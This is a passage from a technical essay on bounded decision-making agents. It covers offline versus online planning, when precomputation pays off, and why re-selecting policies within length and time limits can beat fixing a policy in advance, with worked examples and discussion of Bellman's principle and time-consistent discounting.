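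These figures come from the search method AEMS2, which first examines likely futures whose values are still very uncertain. Searching every possibility two steps ahead instead raised the simple policy's return only to 10.30. Another method spent its time on sequences of moves, never evaluated the sensor, and left the return at 7.35. An agent that thinks again before every action can therefore still waste nearly all of its thinking if its search method is poorly chosen.

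Even a good method like AEMS2 examines many futures that don't happen. After each observation, it keeps the part of its search that is still relevant and deletes the rest. It could reuse 36 to 38 per cent of its search from one step to the next in RockSample, where an action has at most two possible observations, but less than 2 per cent in a variant with 128 possible observations.

Offline work still helps, because the online search has to stop somewhere and needs an estimate of the value beyond that point. Suppose this estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and each step into the future multiplies the weight of rewards by $\gamma<1$. A complete search $D$ steps ahead then reduces the error to at most $\gamma^D\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.95$, it takes 14 steps to halve the error. With 13 actions and 2 observations, a complete search of that depth has $26^{14}$ branches, or about $6\times10^{19}$.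 Halving the error of the offline estimate gives the same guarantee without any extra search.

In a larger version of RockSample, Ross and colleagues varied both offline and online computing time. Better offline preparation made a large difference when the robot had less than a second to choose each action, but the difference became insignificant when it had more time. They conclude that a robot with a tenth of a second per action may need a good offline policy, while a program that manages investments and can compute for several minutes can use a very rough one.

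### When preparation pays

The case for advance work rests mainly on reuse. *From Grind to Grasp* uses the term "work-reducing information" for anything an agent keeps that reduces the work of getting the same result later. Its example is a chess endgame table, which stores the results for positions with few pieces left. Building the table takes a great deal of computation, but afterwards a program can look up the result in every game that reaches one of those positions. Software libraries similarly let programmers call an existing routine to solve a system of equations instead of writing their own.

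The value of such a resource depends on what it helps the agent do later and on the work of obtaining and maintaining it. Let $C$ be the cost of preparing a result, including upkeep, and $N$ the number of times the agent will use it. If each use saves $s$, which is the cost of working the result out afresh minus the cost of looking it up, then preparing it pays when

$$C < N\,s$$

A table of complete histories does badly by this standard. Each history is longer than the one before, so an agent can't use any entry twice in the same lifetime. $N$ can exceed 1 only if many agents (or many runs of the same agent) share the table, or if one entry covers many histories, as Blockhead's rules do.

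The extra preparation in RockSample illustrates the first possibility. Combined with online search, it raised the return by 0.62, or about 3 per cent, but took 2,414 seconds. That is hardly worthwhile for a robot that runs once. But Ross and colleagues ran each method 5,120 times, which spreads the preparation out to about half a second per run. They also tried saving what online search had computed about particular beliefs. In large problems, this usually took a few thousand runs to improve the results at all, and one method often ran out of memory first.

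Time can also be worth more during the run than before it. *Computational Limits*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that taking ten minutes to find out what would have been best ten minutes ago is of little use. If a second of computing during the run is worth $r$ seconds beforehand, and the agent needs a certain result with probability $p$, then preparing that result for a single run is worthwhile when $pr>1$ (ignoring the time to look it up). In the 20-cycle example with equally likely percepts, the agent needs any particular row for the last cycle with probability $1/2^{19}$. Preparing that row makes sense only if a second during the run is worth more than 524,288 seconds beforehand, or about six days. For a row in the second cycle, the threshold is two seconds.

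An agent that prepares in advance may run out of memory before it runs out of preparation time. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, studies games like chess in which each player can ask an oracle for strong moves before the game but can memorise only a limited number of them. He gives efficient algorithms for finding the best set of moves to memorise against a given opponent, and for finding strategies close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain much by preparing differently. He also used the first algorithm to test the chess program Stockfish.

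What the agent should memorise depends on how predictable its environment is. If the two percepts in the 20-cycle example are equally likely, the 1,023 rows for the first ten cycles cover half of the agent's decisions, and the other half takes more than a million rows. If one percept instead has a probability of 0.95 in every cycle, storing only the 20 rows for the history in which that percept always occurs covers 12.8 of the 20 decisions on average. With equally likely percepts, those 20 rows would cover about two.

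Ginsberg writes that he would not call this sort of preparation impractical, even if it covered every reasonably likely contingency and the "vaguely likely ones" too. In the example, though, the agent has a 62 per cent chance of meeting at least one unexpected percept before its last decision. After that, its 20 stored rows are useless, and it has to plan again or use the designer's default.

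## Why do specialised policies do better as the agent learns?

Even if the designer had unlimited computing time, a policy fixed in advance would still have to fit within $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle. At the start many environments are possible, and the policy has to divide its space among them. Once the agent's percepts have ruled some of them out, another policy of the same size can omit the instructions for those and use the space for the environments that remain.

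A policy for many environments may also use part of its $t$ steps to work out which one it is in, while a policy written for one environment can use them all to find a good action. This loss of time is often smaller than the loss of length, because a policy can store the answer and reuse it in later cycles.

An unbounded agent avoids this problem because its best policy can contain complete instructions for every environment, and the unused ones take nothing away from the rest.

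### Eight environments and forty bits

Suppose each of eight equally likely environments needs its own 20-bit rule. A policy can be at most 40 bits long, so it has room for two rules. The agent runs for 100 cycles. The first cycle gives no reward, but its percept reveals the environment. Each later cycle gives a reward of 1 if the agent's current policy contains the right rule, and 0 otherwise.

A policy fixed in advance contains the right rule in two cases out of eight, so its expected total is

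$$\tfrac28\times 99 = 24.75$$

An agent that chooses again after the first cycle can pick a policy with the right rule in every case, and it gets 99. The agent with the fixed policy receives the same percept and also knows which environment it is in, but in six cases out of eight its policy has no rule for that environment.

In the earlier ten-cycle example, adding one more policy to the class was enough to close the gap. Here, a policy that did well in all eight environments would need 160 bits, and no policy in the class has them. The result depends on the length limit as follows:

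| Length limit | Rules that fit | Advance choice | Re-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 | 12.375 | 99 |
| 40 bits | 2 | 24.75 | 99 |
| 80 bits | 4 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 160 bits | 8 | 99 | 99 |

In general, with $N$ equally likely environments, room for $k$ rules (between 1 and $N$) and $m$ cycles, re-selection gains $(1-k/N)(m-1)$. The gain is zero when every rule fits, and small when the designer can guess the environment well. If two of the eight environments had a combined probability of 0.9, she would store their rules, and the fixed policy's expected value would be 89.1.

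The table also assumes that the eight rules have nothing in common. If a 40-bit program could compute all of them from the environment's number, advance choice would get 99 too. Re-selection also needs a chooser that stores all eight rules or can work them out, and the calculation doesn't count the chooser's length or running time.

### Tracking in an unchanging world

Machine learning has a related distinction between converging learners, which gradually settle on one solution and keep it, and tracking learners, which keep adjusting their solution to recent experience. Tracking helps when the world changes, and *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that it can also beat every converging learner when the world stays the same.

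Anna Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), describes an agent that wanders between a black region and a white region and has to predict the colour of the region it is in. The agent only sometimes looks at the colour, and it has very little memory. Although the regions never change, tracking improved on the best fixed memory by up to a factor of three.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's memory holds a single number, the probability that the next colour it sees will be black. Its penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the colour that then appears. It spends half its time in each region, so the best fixed number is ½, and the penalty is always 1. Now let the agent reset the number after each look. If the next colour matches the last one 95 per cent of the time, the agent can give the last colour a probability of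 0.95, and its average penalty is

$$0.95\log_2\frac1{0.95}+0.05\log_2\frac1{0.05}\approx 0.29$$

Tracking would gain nothing if the next colour matched the last one only half the time. It works because of what Koop calls temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to stay the same over short periods. She improved the predictions further by letting the memory fade when the agent had not looked for a while.

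Koop also tested tracking in the game of Go, on a 5 by 5 board. She used versions of RLGO, a program by David Silver and collaborators that estimates the chance of winning from small patterns of stones. The program gives each pattern a weight, adds up the weights of the patterns on the board, and converts the total into a probability. The converging version learned one set of weights for all games. The tracking version began each game with no knowledge and learned during the game by simulating how play might continue from each position it reached. It won most of its games against the converging version, although it spent less time learning overall.

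The mechanism from the eight-environment example also applies within a single game of Go. A pattern may be strong in one position and useless in another, so one weight for every game has to be a compromise. Once a game is under way, most positions can no longer occur, and the weight can be adjusted to fit those that remain possible. But Koop's best player combined both kinds of memory, with stable weights for what usually holds and temporary ones for the current game.

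These experiments are good evidence for specialisation but not for re-selection. Their "fixed solution" is a set of weights that has stopped changing. A tracking learner, including its rule for updating the weights, is also a policy in the sense used here, since it gives an action for every history. So a designer could choose it in advance if it fitted within the agent's limits.

### When forgetting costs little

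A learner that replaces old knowledge with new may need the old knowledge again. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging such learners by their reward alone. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act from rewards, and continual learning is the part of machine learning concerned with agents that never finish learning. The proposed goal is to maximise average reward over an endless life:

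$$\max_\pi\;\liminf_{T\to\infty}\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1}\right]\quad\text{with limited computation per step}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$. The lower limit, liminf, covers cases where the average never converges. Researchers often test whether a learner can still do its old tasks, but under this measure an old skill counts only if it earns reward later. An agent loses no reward by forgetting a skill it never needs again, and loses little by forgetting one it does need again if it can relearn it quickly.

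Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large agent learns both patterns and then has no more to learn. A small agent has room for only one, so it does better to relearn each season's pattern when that season arrives. It never finishes learning, even though the two patterns stay the same, and it falls short of the large agent again after every change of season. Kumar and colleagues compare the small agent to a person who has to work out every year how to fill in the same tax forms.

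Whether relearning beats a fixed policy depends on how quickly the agent relearns. Suppose the eight environments in the earlier example occur in turn, each for $L$ cycles, and the agent needs $c$ cycles to relearn a rule. Relearning every time earns $1-c/L$ per cycle on average. A fixed policy with two rules earns ¼, so relearning does better if $c$ is less than three quarters of $L$. Relearning can therefore take up to 74 cycles if each environment lasts 100 cycles, but no more than 7 if each lasts 10.

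The agent can do better still by keeping one rule permanently and using the other 20 bits for whichever environment it is in. If relearning takes 20 cycles and each turn lasts 100, this raises the average from 0.8 to 0.825. This arrangement resembles the two kinds of memory in Koop's best Go player.

Re-selection avoids this difficulty because the agent can return to a policy it dropped long ago as soon as that policy becomes the best. A learner that overwrites its only copy of a rule has to relearn it.

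Some systems in practical use do something in between. Kumar and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the agent trains a new neural network at the end of each month on the last twelve months of data, then uses it for the next month. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters.) This roughly amounts to re-selecting once a month from the class of networks of a given size. Kumar and colleagues consider this arrangement wasteful, because each new network gets no benefit from the computation used to train earlier ones. Training also takes too much computation for the agent to replace its network more often.

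### A world bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis of Javed and Sutton (2024) holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. An agent may therefore never have room for the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one, so specialisation may still be useful as agents get larger.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the agent's limit from its place in the world instead of imposing one. Their agent is part of its environment, whereas Hutter's stands outside it. Their example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so some finite region of the grid could contain an agent. That agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of the region that stores its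 internal state, and there will always be some behaviour it cannot produce.

This is a convincing argument that no agent can have room for everything. It doesn't follow that an agent must keep adapting, since the behaviours it lacks may be ones it never needs. Lewandowski and colleagues get the second conclusion by giving the agent a special goal, which they call interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $y$. Interactivity is then

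$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

This measure is high when the agent's future behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. No program can compute $K$ in general, so the paper's practical version compares the prediction errors the agent would make if it stopped learning now with those it would make if it kept learning. The paper proves that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if the agent stops learning, it does worse than it could.

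The second half of that theorem is almost true by definition. If the agent stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the difference is zero. The theorem therefore describes agents whose goal rewards continued learning. An agent with an ordinary reward might do well with a fixed policy.

The experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues is more informative about whether real learners can keep adapting. The agent observed only its own actions and tried to make them predictable to a learner but unpredictable to one that had stopped learning. The researchers compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. In one, every layer was linear. The other used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear network kept up its interactivity, more so when it was deeper, while the ReLU network's interactivity collapsed. So a learner that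 ought to specialise again may have lost the ability to do so.

### What more computing time adds

The eight-environment example limited only the policy's length. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) study the time limit separately. They consider policies that choose between two actions based on the current state. If the state is a string of $n$ bits, a policy in the class $\Pi_g$ must choose within $g(n)$ steps. Every policy must also be shorter than a fixed length $K_{\max}$.

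Their policy hierarchy theorem uses two time limits, $g$ and $t$, where $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$. It states that there is an environment in which some policy that runs in time of order $t(n)$ acts perfectly, while every policy in $\Pi_g$ does arbitrarily worse.

The proof builds an environment in which every fast policy meets a description of itself:

1. Each state consists of the description of some program $M$, followed by a 1 and a row of zeros. The agent sees the state and chooses one action, and the episode ends.
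2. A slower program $D$ simulates $M$ on that same state for a limited time and does the opposite of what $M$ does. The reward is 0 for agreeing with $D$ and $-R$ for disagreeing.
3. Every fast policy is carried out by some program. When the state describes that program and the row of zeros is long enough, $D$ has time to complete the simulation, and the policy gets $-R$.
4. The length limit leaves only finitely many programs, so a single minimum number of zeros is enough for all of them. Each description comes up with probability $1/(2^{K_{\max}+1}-2)$, so the expected reward of any fast policy is at most

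$$-\frac{R}{2^{K_{\max}+1}-2}$$

The environment's designer can make $R$ as large as she likes. The trick resembles Leike and Hutter's contrary environment, except that here a slower program can carry out the best policy.

The agent has nothing to learn in this environment, because the state contains all the relevant information and the episode ends after one action. The theorem shows that a tighter time limit can lower the best possible reward even for an agent that knows everything about its environment. It is not evidence that policies should become narrower as the agent learns.

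Re-selection would still do perfectly if the chooser could rank the fast policies after seeing the state. In any single state, either "always take the first action" or "always take the second" is right, and both are extremely short and fast. But the chooser has to do the work of $D$ to find out which. The policy stays within its time limit only because all the difficult computation happens outside it, so comparisons that leave out the chooser's time call for caution.

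Ghugare and colleagues also ran experiments on 31 tasks. They used a network that applies one small block of computation repeatedly before it chooses an action. Changing the number of repetitions changes the computing time but leaves the number of parameters the same. They compared it with a plain network of similar size and with a residual network, a deeper design with about five times as many parameters, which also used about twice as much computation. In "boxpick" tasks the agent carries boxes to targets on a grid. In "lights out", pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the agent has to reach a given pattern. These are some of the success rates on the training tasks, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

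| Task | Repeated block, 10 steps | Residual network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, four boxes to a neighbouring quarter | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Boxpick, two of four boxes out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights out, 3 × 3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights out, 4 × 5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The residual network had more computation but mostly did worse, so the design of the network clearly matters too, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of time. A better test is to vary the number of repetitions in the same network. Going from one repetition to ten raised performance by up to ten times on difficult tasks, although on the boxpick and lights-out tasks the best result often came at five.

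Another experiment tested whether the extra computing helped the agent collect better experience or make better use of it. One agent acted using a single repetition, while a second learned from the first agent's records using five repetitions. The second agent improved greatly, even though the first did badly. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could express with more computation.

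More time can also reduce the need to specialise, because a short program can work out answers that it has no room to store, as Jonsson and Backstrom's small but slow plans do. In the eight-environment example, a looser time limit might allow one 40-bit program to compute all eight rules, but only if the rules share some structure, because eight unrelated 20-bit rules can't be compressed into 40 bits however long the program runs.

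### Specialising on a mistake

A narrow policy can fit everything the agent has seen and still fail later. Ghugare and colleagues prove this in a second theorem, which again compares a fast class of policies with a slower one. The agent has to give a series of correct answers to reach its goal, and longer tasks need longer series. If the training tasks are all short, a fast policy can store their answers and match the best slow policy exactly on those tasks, but it fails on infinitely many longer ones. An agent that judged policies by the training tasks would have no reason to prefer the slower, more general one.

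Nor does learning always narrow the possibilities correctly. Suppose the first percept in the eight-environment example names the right environment only with probability $c$, and is otherwise equally likely to name any of the other seven. The agent takes the named rule, adds one of the others at random, and never reconsiders. Its expected total is

$$99\left(c+\frac{1-c}{7}\right)$$

This equals the fixed policy's 24.75 when $c$ is ⅛, which is no better than a random guess. On average, then, specialising does better even on quite poor evidence. But it is riskier in a single life. With $c=0.9$ the average is about 90.5, yet about one agent in twelve gets nothing.

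An agent that keeps ranking its policies can usually recover from such an error. If it treats the named environment as probable rather than certain, the first zero is evidence against that environment, and the agent can try other rules. But even exact re-selection is guaranteed to do at least as well in expectation as choosing in advance only if the agent's prior is correct.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why a small agent's prior may leave out the true environment. The agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot consider every way that world might be. The universal mixture includes every computable environment, but the finite priors that a computer can evaluate do not. Suppose an agent knows of only eight environments and is in a ninth, which produces the same first percept as the third. The agent will choose its whole policy to suit the third,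 then rule that one out as well when the rewards fail to arrive. No environment on its list then fits the history, so the formula for the value of a policy divides by zero.

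## Why does the best policy in a limited class change over time?

An unbounded agent with a constant goal never needs to give up the policy that ranked highest at the start, but a bounded agent that specialises as it learns may have to. One step in the proof for the unbounded agent fails when the class of policies is limited.

### Bellman's principle

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman built a general method for decision problems on one idea: a policy that is best from the start is also best from every situation it can lead to. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, write that this has become almost an axiom of the field. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value that any policy at all has after history $h$. Then

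$$V^*(h)=\max_y\;\mathbb E\big[\,r+V^*(hyx)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the percept that follows action $y$, $r$ is its reward, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over possible percepts. An agent can therefore find its best actions by working backwards from the last cycle.

Why should the principle hold? Suppose that $p^*$ is the best policy at the start and reaches history $h$ with some positive probability $P(h)$. Suppose also that another policy $q$ has a higher value than $p^*$ after $h$. Then we can join the two. The joined policy follows $p^*$ unless $h$ occurs, and follows $q$ from that point on if it does. Its value at the start is

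$$V^{p^*}(\epsilon)+P(h)\,\big[V^q(h)-V^{p^*}(h)\big]$$

The second term is positive, so the joined policy beats $p^*$ at the start. But $p^*$ was the best policy, so no such $q$ can exist.

### The joined policy may not fit

This argument works only if the joined policy belongs to the class. An unlimited class always contains it, but in $\Pi_{l,t}$ a single program of at most $l$ bits would have to contain $p^*$, $q$ and a test that recognises $h$. If $p^*$ and $q$ each use all the available bits and have little in common, no such program exists.

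The joined policy can also be too slow, because $q$ may need intermediate results that it would have computed in earlier cycles. The joined program could run $q$ in the background from the beginning, but that takes up to $2t$ steps per cycle. Or it could wait until $h$ occurs and then run all of $q$'s earlier cycles at once, but that might take far more than $t$ steps.

In the ten-cycle example, "always $b$" is worth 9 more than "always $a$" after a first reward of 0, which has probability 0.4. A joined policy that goes over to $b$ at that point would be worth

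$$6+0.4\times(9-0)=9.6$$

This policy isn't in the class, so "always $a$" keeps its first place at the start.

The same formula limits how much an agent can gain by switching. Let $l'$ and $t'$ be limits generous enough for the joined policy, and write $V^*_{l,t}$ for the highest value at the start among policies within limits $l$ and $t$. The joined policy is worth at most $V^*_{l',t'}$, so

$$V^q(h)-V^{p^*}(h)\;\le\;\frac{V^*_{l',t'}-V^*_{l,t}}{P(h)}$$

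If allowing policies a little more length and time would barely improve the advance choice, the agent can gain a lot by switching only after an unlikely history. In the example with eight environments and 40-bit policies, a third rule would raise the value of the advance choice from 24.75 to 37.125. Each environment has probability ⅛, so the agent can gain at most $12.375\div\tfrac18=99$ by switching. It gains exactly that much when its first percept identifies an environment for which it has no rule.

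A weaker form of Bellman's principle still holds in a limited class. After $h$, the policy chosen in advance, $p^*$, does at least as well as any other member of the class that behaves like it on every history that doesn't begin with $h$. If one of those members did better after $h$, it would also have done better at the start.

Chong and colleagues prove something similar for a different kind of limit. Their starting point is an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. With probability ½ the agent enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in "bad" states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where it can choose a region that pays \$10 per step or one that pays \$20. In the \$20 region it spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. The agent's expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. Choosing the \$20 region would bring it to

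$$\tfrac12\,(0.2+0.1)=0.15$$

so the best permitted policy chooses \$10. Yet an agent that started at $y$ under the same limit would choose \$20, because 10 per cent is within it.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by working out how much of the limit is left at $y$. The other branch uses up part of the limit, so at $y$ the agent may spend only 5 per cent of its time in bad states. Under this tighter limit, \$10 is the right choice. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because the agent at $y$ still has to account for the other region even though it already knows it didn't enter it.

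That complaint is a stronger objection to a policy fixed in advance. Haviv's limit applies to an average over both branches, so an agent that switches to \$20 breaks it. The length limit, by contrast, applies to whatever program is running now. An agent that replaces one 40-bit program with another stays within 40 bits the whole time, and it has no reason to keep instructions that it can no longer use.

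*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) defines consistency by comparing the agent's original plan only with the policies it has left itself free to choose, so any policy fixed in advance counts as consistent. For example, an investor who may only buy shares once and then hold them is consistent because the investor has no other choice left. The definition used here compares the plan with the whole class after every history, so it shows whether the agent would want to switch if it could.

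### When the agent's goal changes

An agent's plans can also change because its preferences do. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It divides a reward that is $n$ days away by $1+\kappa n$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa=1$, the two rewards are at first worth

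$$\frac{100}{31}\approx3.23\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{110}{32}\approx3.44$$

and thirty days later they are worth 100 and 55. Nothing new has happened in between, and no better plan has become possible. The person has simply begun to weigh the same two payments differently.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition for avoiding such reversals. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives in cycle $k$ to a reward in cycle $t$. An agent with an unlimited class of policies is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k>0$ such that

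$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In words, the relative weight of any two future rewards must never change. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't affect the ranking of policies. To see why it is necessary, suppose the relative weight of two dates did change between cycle 1 and cycle $k$. The agent could then face a choice between a reward of 1 at the later date and a slightly smaller reward at the earlier one. If the smaller reward were the right size, the agent would prefer one option in cycle 1 and the other in cycle $k$.

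If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same factor for each cycle of delay, meets the condition. The economist Robert Strotz showed this for continuous time in 1955.

An agent with a sliding horizon fails the condition, and in an example from Lattimore and Hutter, such an agent never earns any reward. At each step, the agent can leave a path and collect a reward, or carry on and get nothing for now. The reward for leaving is ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one prefers ⅔ at the next step to ½ now, so it carries on. At the second step it prefers ¾ to ⅔ and carries on again. The same happens at every later step, so it never leaves. An agent that discounts geometrically by a factor of 0.9 plans at the start to leave at the third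 step, and does.

Small violations of the condition cause much smaller losses. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured by the agent's original preferences, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights between consecutive cycles, plus a term for rewards in the distant future. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step but can only look 50 steps ahead loses at most about 0.05 over the first 50 steps, out of a possible total of about 9.

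Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in a simulation. They gave the agent the true environment, so it had nothing to learn. One action paid 4 almost immediately. The other paid nothing for five steps and then 1,000 on the sixth. In each of 200 cycles they compared the agent's action with what it had planned one cycle earlier. Power discounting, in the last row, gives a reward in cycle $t$ the weight $t^{-\beta}$, counting from the start of the agent's life:

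| Discounting | Behaviour | Actions against the previous plan | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.4 or less | Always takes the small reward | 0 | 792 |
| Geometric, factor 0.6 or more | Always works towards the large one | 0 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | Takes the small one, planning to go for the large one next | 200 | 792 |
| Power, $\beta=1.01$ | Small rewards at first, large ones later | 0 | 15,412 |

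At $\kappa=1.8$, the hyperbolic agent made the same plan in every cycle and never carried it out. No other value of $\kappa$ between 1 and 3 produced inconsistent actions. This result needs some caution because, by the formula in the paper, the large reward should be worth about 100 at $\kappa=1.8$ and ten small ones together about 9, so the agent should have gone for the large reward immediately. Larger values of $\kappa$ also made the agent more patient, when they should make it less patient. The simulation shows that an agent can postpone forever, but it probably doesn't show which value of $\kappa$ makes a hyperbolic agent do so.

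The agent with power discounting changed its behaviour completely after about 100 cycles while still following its original plan. Its discount weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition, and it becomes more patient with age, as the best plan at the start required. A change in an agent's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the agent has changed its plan.

The bounded agent's goal is to maximize total reward over a fixed lifetime. Every remaining reward always has weight 1, so the condition holds with $\alpha_k=1$. The agent still changes its policy, because the best policy that fits within $l$ bits and $t$ steps depends on the history so far. Removing those limits would stop this agent from changing its policy, but it wouldn't help the agent with the sliding horizon, which could already choose any policy.

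### Why re-selection is never worse in expectation

When preferences change, the agent's later choices can be bad by its original standards. The agent that never leaves the path is an extreme case. A bounded agent with a constant goal applies the same standard in every cycle, so each switch to a better policy is an improvement by the original standard too. This leads to a general result. Re-selection has at least as high an expected total reward as advance choice if five conditions hold:

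- The agent calculates the values of policies exactly.
- It adds up its rewards over a fixed lifetime.
- Computation is free, so ranking the policies again costs no reward or time.
- The policy in use stays available after every history, with whatever intermediate results it needs.
- The environment responds only to the agent's actions and not to how the agent chose them.

Let $M(h)$ be the highest value of any policy in the class after history $h$, and let $W(h)$ be the expected future reward of an agent that re-selects its policy from $h$ onward. The proof works backwards from the end of the agent's life to show that $W(h)\ge M(h)$ for every history $h$.

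After the last cycle no reward remains, so both are zero. Now assume that the claim holds for every history one cycle longer than $h$. At $h$, re-selection picks a policy $p$ whose value is $M(h)$ and performs its action $y$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
W(h)&=\mathbb E\big[r+W(hyx)\big]\\
&\ge \mathbb E\big[r+M(hyx)\big]\\
&\ge \mathbb E\big[r+V^p(hyx)\big]\\
&=V^p(h)=M(h)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line has no deduction for choosing, because computation is free. The second uses the assumption about longer histories. The third holds because $p$ is still available in the next cycle, so the best policy there is worth at least as much as $p$. In the last line, the value of $p$ splits into the next reward and the value after it. This requires the agent to count later rewards the same way in both cycles, and the percepts after $y$ to have the same probabilities whether the agent follows $p$ for one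 cycle or permanently. $V^p(h)$ equals $M(h)$ because the agent calculated the values exactly and picked the policy with the highest one.

At the empty history, $M(\epsilon)$ is the value of the advance choice, so the result follows. We can also work out the size of the difference. Let $p_k$ be the policy that the agent selects in cycle $k$. Adding up the rewards cycle by cycle gives

$$W(\epsilon)-M(\epsilon)=\sum_{k=2}^{m}\mathbb E\big[M(h_{<k})-V^{p_{k-1}}(h_{<k})\big]$$

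Each term is the amount by which the best policy in cycle $k$ beats the one selected in the cycle before, so no term can be negative. In the ten-cycle example, the only positive term comes in cycle 2, when the agent switches from a policy worth 0 to one worth 9 with probability 0.4. This term is 3.6, the difference between 9.6 and 6. If the advance choice is time-consistent and the agent keeps its current policy when there is a tie, every term is zero and the two rules earn the same.

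The expectation uses the agent's own prior. An individual agent can still lose by switching, as in the eight-environment example, where the first percept is unreliable.

Control engineers have published a similar result. The procedure closest to re-selection in Chang's *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching* is policy switching. A controller has a set of policies and the expected future cost of each from every state. In each state, it takes the action given by the policy with the lowest expected cost from that state. Its expected cost is then no higher than that of any policy in the set, whatever state it starts from. Chang credits this result to a 2004 paper with Givan and Chong. The agent in this result has an infinite lifetime and discounts geometrically, so the condition that lifetime be fixed is stricter than necessary. The important condition is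 that the relative weights of future rewards stay constant.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) describe another case, in which the limited class contains only fixed sequences of actions. A controller can choose the best sequence at the start and carry it out regardless of what it observes. Or it can use its observations to choose the best remaining sequence at every stage, and perform only the first action. The second method never has a higher expected cost, a result the notes take from a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. The notes describe this result as not "terribly exciting", since the best fixed sequence is often very bad when the environment is unpredictable. They also mention a controller that replaces random disturbances with typical values and can do worse than the best fixed sequence. The proof doesn't apply to this controller because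 it doesn't calculate exact values.

The remark about fixed sequences also applies to bounded agents. Re-selection does at least as well as the best fixed policy in its class, but that policy may be poor, and the result doesn't guarantee performance close to the best the agent could achieve.

### Does the agent foresee its later choices?

An agent that re-selects its policy in every cycle ranks the policies as if it were going to follow the winner for the rest of its life. This assumption is false, because the agent ranks them again in the next cycle. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes time-inconsistency as this sort of mistake, in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own actions.

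Economists distinguish several ways of dealing with a best plan that changes over time. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a naive decision-maker, who doesn't realise that his plans will change. He solves the problem again at each moment and acts only on the current solution. A decision-maker who does realise it, and who is able to commit himself, can choose a plan at the start and keep to it even if he later prefers another. These two procedures have the same form as re-selection and advance choice, respectively.

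An agent may also know that its plans will change but be unable to commit to its current one. According to *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), the best it can do is guess what its successors will do and plan accordingly. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player per cycle. Each player chooses a single action and weighs the resulting rewards in its own way.

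In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 in the first cycle and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 immediately in the second cycle, or 1 followed by 3. The first player weights the three cycles 2, 1 and 2, while the second player weights the remaining two 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Worth to the first player | Worth to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
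| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it hopes for the 9 in the bottom row. In the second cycle it prefers the middle row, and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at once and gets 8. It would get 9 if it could bind itself in advance to the bottom row, as a recovering alcoholic might pour away the drink in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening.

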